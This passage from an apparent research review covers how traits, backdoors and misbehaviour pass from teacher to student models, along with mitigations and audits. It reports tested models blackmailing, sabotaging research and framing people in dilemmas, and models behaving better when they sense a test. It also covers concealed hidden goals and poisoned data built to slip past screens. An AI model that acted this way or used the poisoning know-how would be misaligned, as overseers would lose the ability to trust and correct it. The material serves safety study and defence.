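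SALVE also recovered the trait from datasets that had little effect on the student. This supports Hu and colleagues' view that the data reliably contain the trait and that transfer depends on how the student trains. It also means a positive result from SALVE doesn't show that a student trained on the data will acquire the trait.

When the preference data was selected for flattery or harmfulness, at least one of three attempts usually produced a prompt from which another model could guess the trait. Randomly selected data almost never allowed such a guess. But the recovered prompts can include invented details, such as strong opinions about carbohydrates in one of the prompts for flattery. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets that they had built to contain a trait. A single prompt may also capture only a dataset's most prominent effect, so a weaker trait could go unnoticed.

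### Preventing the transfer

In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a trait from transferring by rewording the prompts in worked solutions to mathematics problems, because rewording should disrupt any hidden pattern. The trait still transferred in many cases. Freezing the network's early layers reduced the transfer only partly, and the more layers they froze, the less mathematics the student learned.

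Their own method, liminal training, penalises the student for moving away from the original model:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × KL(original ‖ student)

They trained for three epochs, holding λ at 1 during the first and then reducing it steadily to zero. Across five models trained on number sequences, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.0 points, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. With mathematics solutions, liminal training reduced the increase from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the students improved at mathematics by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 under ordinary fine-tuning. However, the Llama student lost 7.3 points of its improvement in mathematics, and the Gemma student still became 4.1 points more likely to name the animal.

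A penalty in the first epoch worked much better than one in the last, when the student had already begun to acquire the trait. The student's preference could also rise sharply and fall back during training, so a test at the end may miss a trait that the student had for a while.

Liu and colleagues penalise movement only in the direction of a specified trait, and only when it exceeds normal variation. In their Qwen experiments, this reduced harmful answers from 29.5% to 6.4% and the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. The preference for dogs was harder to suppress, falling from 28.9% to 13.6%, but the original model already named dogs 10.3% of the time. In the Llama experiments with animals, the penalty lowered accuracy by about 4 points. An ordinary penalty on all movement away from the original Qwen model reduced harmful answers by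 as much as the targeted penalty did, but lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

Liminal training has the advantage that the developer doesn't have to know what to look for. Liu and colleagues' method requires someone to name the trait before training starts, and a prompt recovered by SALVE might make it possible to name it.

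## Whether to learn from a teacher that cannot be fully checked

Developers often train a student on the outputs of a teacher they can't inspect, using more demonstrations than anyone could read. The usual justification is that the student will be safe if the teacher's examples look right. This argument has four premises:

- A sample of the teacher's answers shows how competent it is.
- The examples show everything the student will learn from them.
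- The student will generalize from the examples as the teacher would.
- Someone will notice any errors that remain.

### What a sample of answers shows

Random checks can reveal a lot about a teacher even if we don't know how it works. If the teacher gets 1% of questions wrong, a random sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake.

Rare errors are much harder to find. Suppose the teacher fails on only one kind of question, which comes up once in 10,000. The same sample has a 3% chance of including such a question. A dataset of a million demonstrations would contain about 100 of them, and if the teacher makes the same mistake every time, the student can learn it. Finding errors also requires someone who knows which answers are right, and in the tasks that motivated the weak-to-strong experiments, nobody can judge that reliably.

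### What the examples show

The student gets only data from the teacher, so whatever it learns from the teacher must be in that data, and a careful enough inspection would in principle find it. The accidental links that let a teacher pass on a preference for owls through numbers also seem to require that the teacher and student be built from the same model, which is not true of most pairs.

But people may not be able to recognise what is in the data, as hidden trait transfer shows. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends that result from preferences to abilities and conduct. The student models became better at counting letters and acquired a tendency to hack in an agentic task. One picked up a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The effect depended heavily on the exact setup. Deliberately misleading data is a further problem. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment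 Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### How the student generalizes

Student models often generalise as their teachers would. Hinton and colleagues' student recognised handwritten 3s even though its training examples included none, and AlphaZero's student came to agree with its teacher on new chess positions. A large and varied set of examples also leaves fewer ways for student and teacher to diverge.

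However, correct examples can fit more than one rule. Suppose that every wolf in the teaching set is standing in snow and every husky is on grass. The teacher recognises wolves by their muzzles and labels every photograph correctly. A student that has learned to detect snow would also label them all correctly, but it would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf. Neither checking the labels nor testing the student on more photographs from the same collection would reveal the problem.

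### Who notices the remaining errors

Developers test their models before release and can measure many failures. If a failure has a good test, there is a reasonable chance of fixing it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

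Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks for them already existed. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets the researchers' errors through. A teacher whose answers people can't assess can be dangerous for the same reason. People may also notice an error only after it has done harm. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives AI systems' cyber exploits against real people and systems as one reason Anthropic now needs more forensic investigation of its models.

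The argument depends mostly on this last premise. If a developer could count on noticing every error before it did any harm, a failure of the other premises would waste only time and money. The argument is therefore quite good for a student that will only solve mathematics problems whose answers a program checks, but much weaker for one that will act on its own in situations unlike its tests.

### A teacher with a bad target

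A teacher can also mislead its student on purpose. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) showed that planting harmful training data, known as data poisoning, has the same mathematical form as teaching. Let D₀ be the original data, D the altered data and θ̂ the student's weights after ordinary training on D.

Attacker: choose D to minimise risk(θ̂) + effort(D, D₀)

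The risk is low when the student turns out as the attacker wants. The earlier version of this problem penalized the teacher for each example it used, whereas this one penalizes the attacker for each change to the data, since changes might attract attention. The two versions otherwise differ only in the target.

One of Mei and Zhu's examples uses the number of days per year that Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, was frozen between 1900 and 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 values falls by about 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming. Someone who wanted to hide this trend with the smallest total change to the values would alter only the first or last one, by about 172 days. To get the smallest sum of squared changes instead, they would alter every value except the middle one, none by more than five days. Anyone looking for odd values would catch the first alteration, but in the second no single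 value looks wrong.

A developer therefore can't recognise a hostile teacher by its methods, because a good teacher would use the same ones.

Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker knows exactly how the student learns, which they call a strong assumption. Devidze and colleagues found that misjudging the student's learning rate can make a lesson fail, and this applies to harmful teachers as well as helpful ones. Keeping the student's training private may therefore offer some protection, though less if the teacher can quiz the student during the lesson. A student that assumes its teacher is helpful is more vulnerable than one that takes examples literally, because it also draws conclusions from what the teacher leaves out.

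### Goals that fit the same conduct

Values are especially hard to teach by demonstration because different goals can lead to the same conduct. Suppose one student tells the truth because it values honesty, and another because it wants to avoid getting caught lying. Both tell the truth whenever a lie would be discovered, so demonstrations of honesty in those situations fit both goals equally well, however many there are. Only examples where a lie would go undetected could distinguish the two goals.

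In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system really could succeed in going rogue. Good motives matter most in these situations, which are also the hardest to demonstrate, because a real one is dangerous by definition and a model may recognise a simulated one as a test.

The student's earlier training on a great deal of human writing makes this problem easier. In that writing, people who behave honestly often do so because they care about honesty, so the student doesn't start out treating every possible goal as equally likely. The teacher can also supply more than examples of its conduct. Zhu and colleagues point out that people can teach with rules and comparisons as well as labelled examples. A refusal explained with "this would deceive the people relying on me" fits a concern for honesty better than a fear of detection.

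But writing an explanation is also a behavior, and a student could learn to produce good explanations without acting on them. Finding out whether explanations help therefore requires experiments.

### Conduct, reasons and stories

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4. Their tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They fine-tuned the model on several sets of demonstrations written by Claude and measured its average rate of misbehavior across the three kinds of test.

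| Demonstrations | Tokens of training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Claude resists temptations like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more explanation of its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Claude behaved well in all of these demonstrations, so better conduct can't explain the fall from 15% to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues got the fuller explanations by giving the teacher an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, which they removed before training. The reasons were in the reply a user would see, not in a hidden reasoning trace.

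The result from the advice set is more surprising, because in that data the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The result depended heavily on the quality of that advice. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly lower than with no demonstrations.

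Training on cases like the test also generalized less well. It improved scores on those cases but not on a separate automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods.

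Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching without demonstrations. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the character's thoughts as it decided what to do. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this narration was necessary, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked. In further experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

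These results are good evidence that teaching reasons adds something that teaching conduct alone doesn't. They probably overstate how well a typical lesson would work, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data and used these tests to compare them. The model also seems to have associated some of what it learned with a particular character, Claude. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the documents, models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

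Seven months later, Lindsey was less optimistic, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that generalized best and Lindsey describes alignment training as a whole. A developer who teaches values by example should therefore expect the training to change behaviour only in situations similar to the examples, unless tests in quite different situations show otherwise.

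In the advice experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used Sonnet 4 to write the advice, although it had misbehaved in 22% of the tests, because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to such misconduct. An unreliable teacher can evidently give good lessons if people supply the principles and the teacher revises its answers to fit them. But in this case the researchers already knew which fault they wanted to correct.

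### A few trusted examples

A developer who can't check a whole dataset may still be able to verify a few examples. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) uses a small verified set to find wrong labels in a much larger one. The method looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make a student trained on the larger set answer the verified examples correctly. A person then checks the labels it proposes to change.

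The method can find systematic errors, which are the ones that students tend to copy. In one experiment, a neural network labelled blurred copies of 400 handwritten digits and got 133 wrong. With 160 verified digits, the method found and correctly relabelled more than half of the errors in fewer than 200 suggestions. In a simpler test, the researchers reversed 24 of 100 points on a wavy curve, so that one of its peaks became a trough. With only three verified points on one side of the peak, the method found errors across all of it. Two other techniques found only the errors close to the verified points.

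Verified examples help only if they bear on the error. If the student already answers them all correctly, they provide no evidence that anything is wrong, however badly it does elsewhere. The method can also raise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues describe three situations in which a student gets verified examples wrong although its training labels are fine:

- The student's possible rules are too simple to include the right one.
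- The verified examples come from an area that the training data barely covers.
- The student has fitted random noise in the data.

The method also can't detect hidden traits, because they can pass through examples with no wrong labels. The evidence for it comes from small, classical learners, and it requires a training problem with a single best solution, which neural networks generally don't have. Verified examples are still useful for testing a large model, but there is less reason to think they could be used to identify which of a million demonstrations caused a fault.

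### Several teachers, or one from another family

Asking several teachers the same questions can reveal mistakes that asking one would not. Suppose three teachers each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. The teachers disagree on 27% of the questions, and if a person settles all of those correctly, only 0.1% of the final answers are wrong.

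If three teachers give the same wrong answers to 10% of questions, comparing their answers won't reveal those errors. Teachers that make independent mistakes are hard to find. Models from one family tend to fail in similar ways, and models from different companies may have learned from the same web pages or from the same third model. A developer can measure how often the teachers' mistakes coincide, but only on questions with known answers.

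Distilling from several teachers might also dilute a hidden trait, as *Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes. Suppose a preference for owls makes one teacher write the digit 7 in 11% of positions instead of 10%. If the student learns from the average of that teacher and four unaffected ones, its target is 10.2%, so the bias is a fifth as large. Averaging doesn't help if all five teachers have the trait, which is quite possible if they started from the same model.

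Using a teacher from a different family is a simpler precaution and has more direct support. The experiments with numbers showed that it blocks most transfer that depends on accidental links inside one model. It doesn't block ordinary mistakes, or patterns that many models respond to in the same way. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that planted behaviour can pass between unrelated models and survive checks on the data, and they recommend auditing the trained student as well.

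The price may be demonstrations that suit the student less well, and no usable soft labels.

### Records of where the data came from

A record of each example's origin should show which model wrote it, what that model was built from, and what system prompt and filters the developer used. The developer can then check whether the teacher and student share starting weights, since sharing them makes hidden transfer more likely. If a teacher later turns out to be faulty, the record also shows which examples to remove and which students to retrain.

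A record of where the examples came from can't show that they are sound, because it could be accurate even if the teacher had an undiscovered trait. The record may also be incomplete or wrong, since web pages contain a lot of unlabelled model-written text and a supplier may have reasons to misreport where its data came from.

The evidence for keeping records is mostly indirect. The experiments on shared starting weights show that it matters which model a teacher was built from. The dispute over what Kimi K3 learned from Claude shows how little outsiders can establish without reliable records. But neither shows how often records would prevent harm.

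### Auditing the student

The student is usually easier to audit than the teacher, because the developer has the student's weights and training data but may have access to the teacher only through a paid service. In March 2025, the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* described an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The team that had neither the weights nor the training data, and could only send the model questions, failed. In a later comparison of eight techniques, the most effective were searching the training data and examining features inside the model, although keyword searches worked only for someone who knew what to look for.

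The exercise was harder than an ordinary audit because the researchers had trained the model to conceal its goal, but easier because they had planted the goal with synthetic documents that an auditor could find. A trait learned from thousands of ordinary-looking demonstrations might leave no such clue.

Behavioural audits can catch a fault whatever its cause, including a fault that nobody could see in the data. But they can give false reassurance if the model recognises that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, but that the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being tested. Audits can also miss a trait if they use the wrong system prompt, as with the Qwen students that had learned to prefer wolves.

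Looking inside the student can help with both problems, and it matters more as models write down less of their thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who reads only such a student's output may see a correct answer and no sign of how the student reached it.
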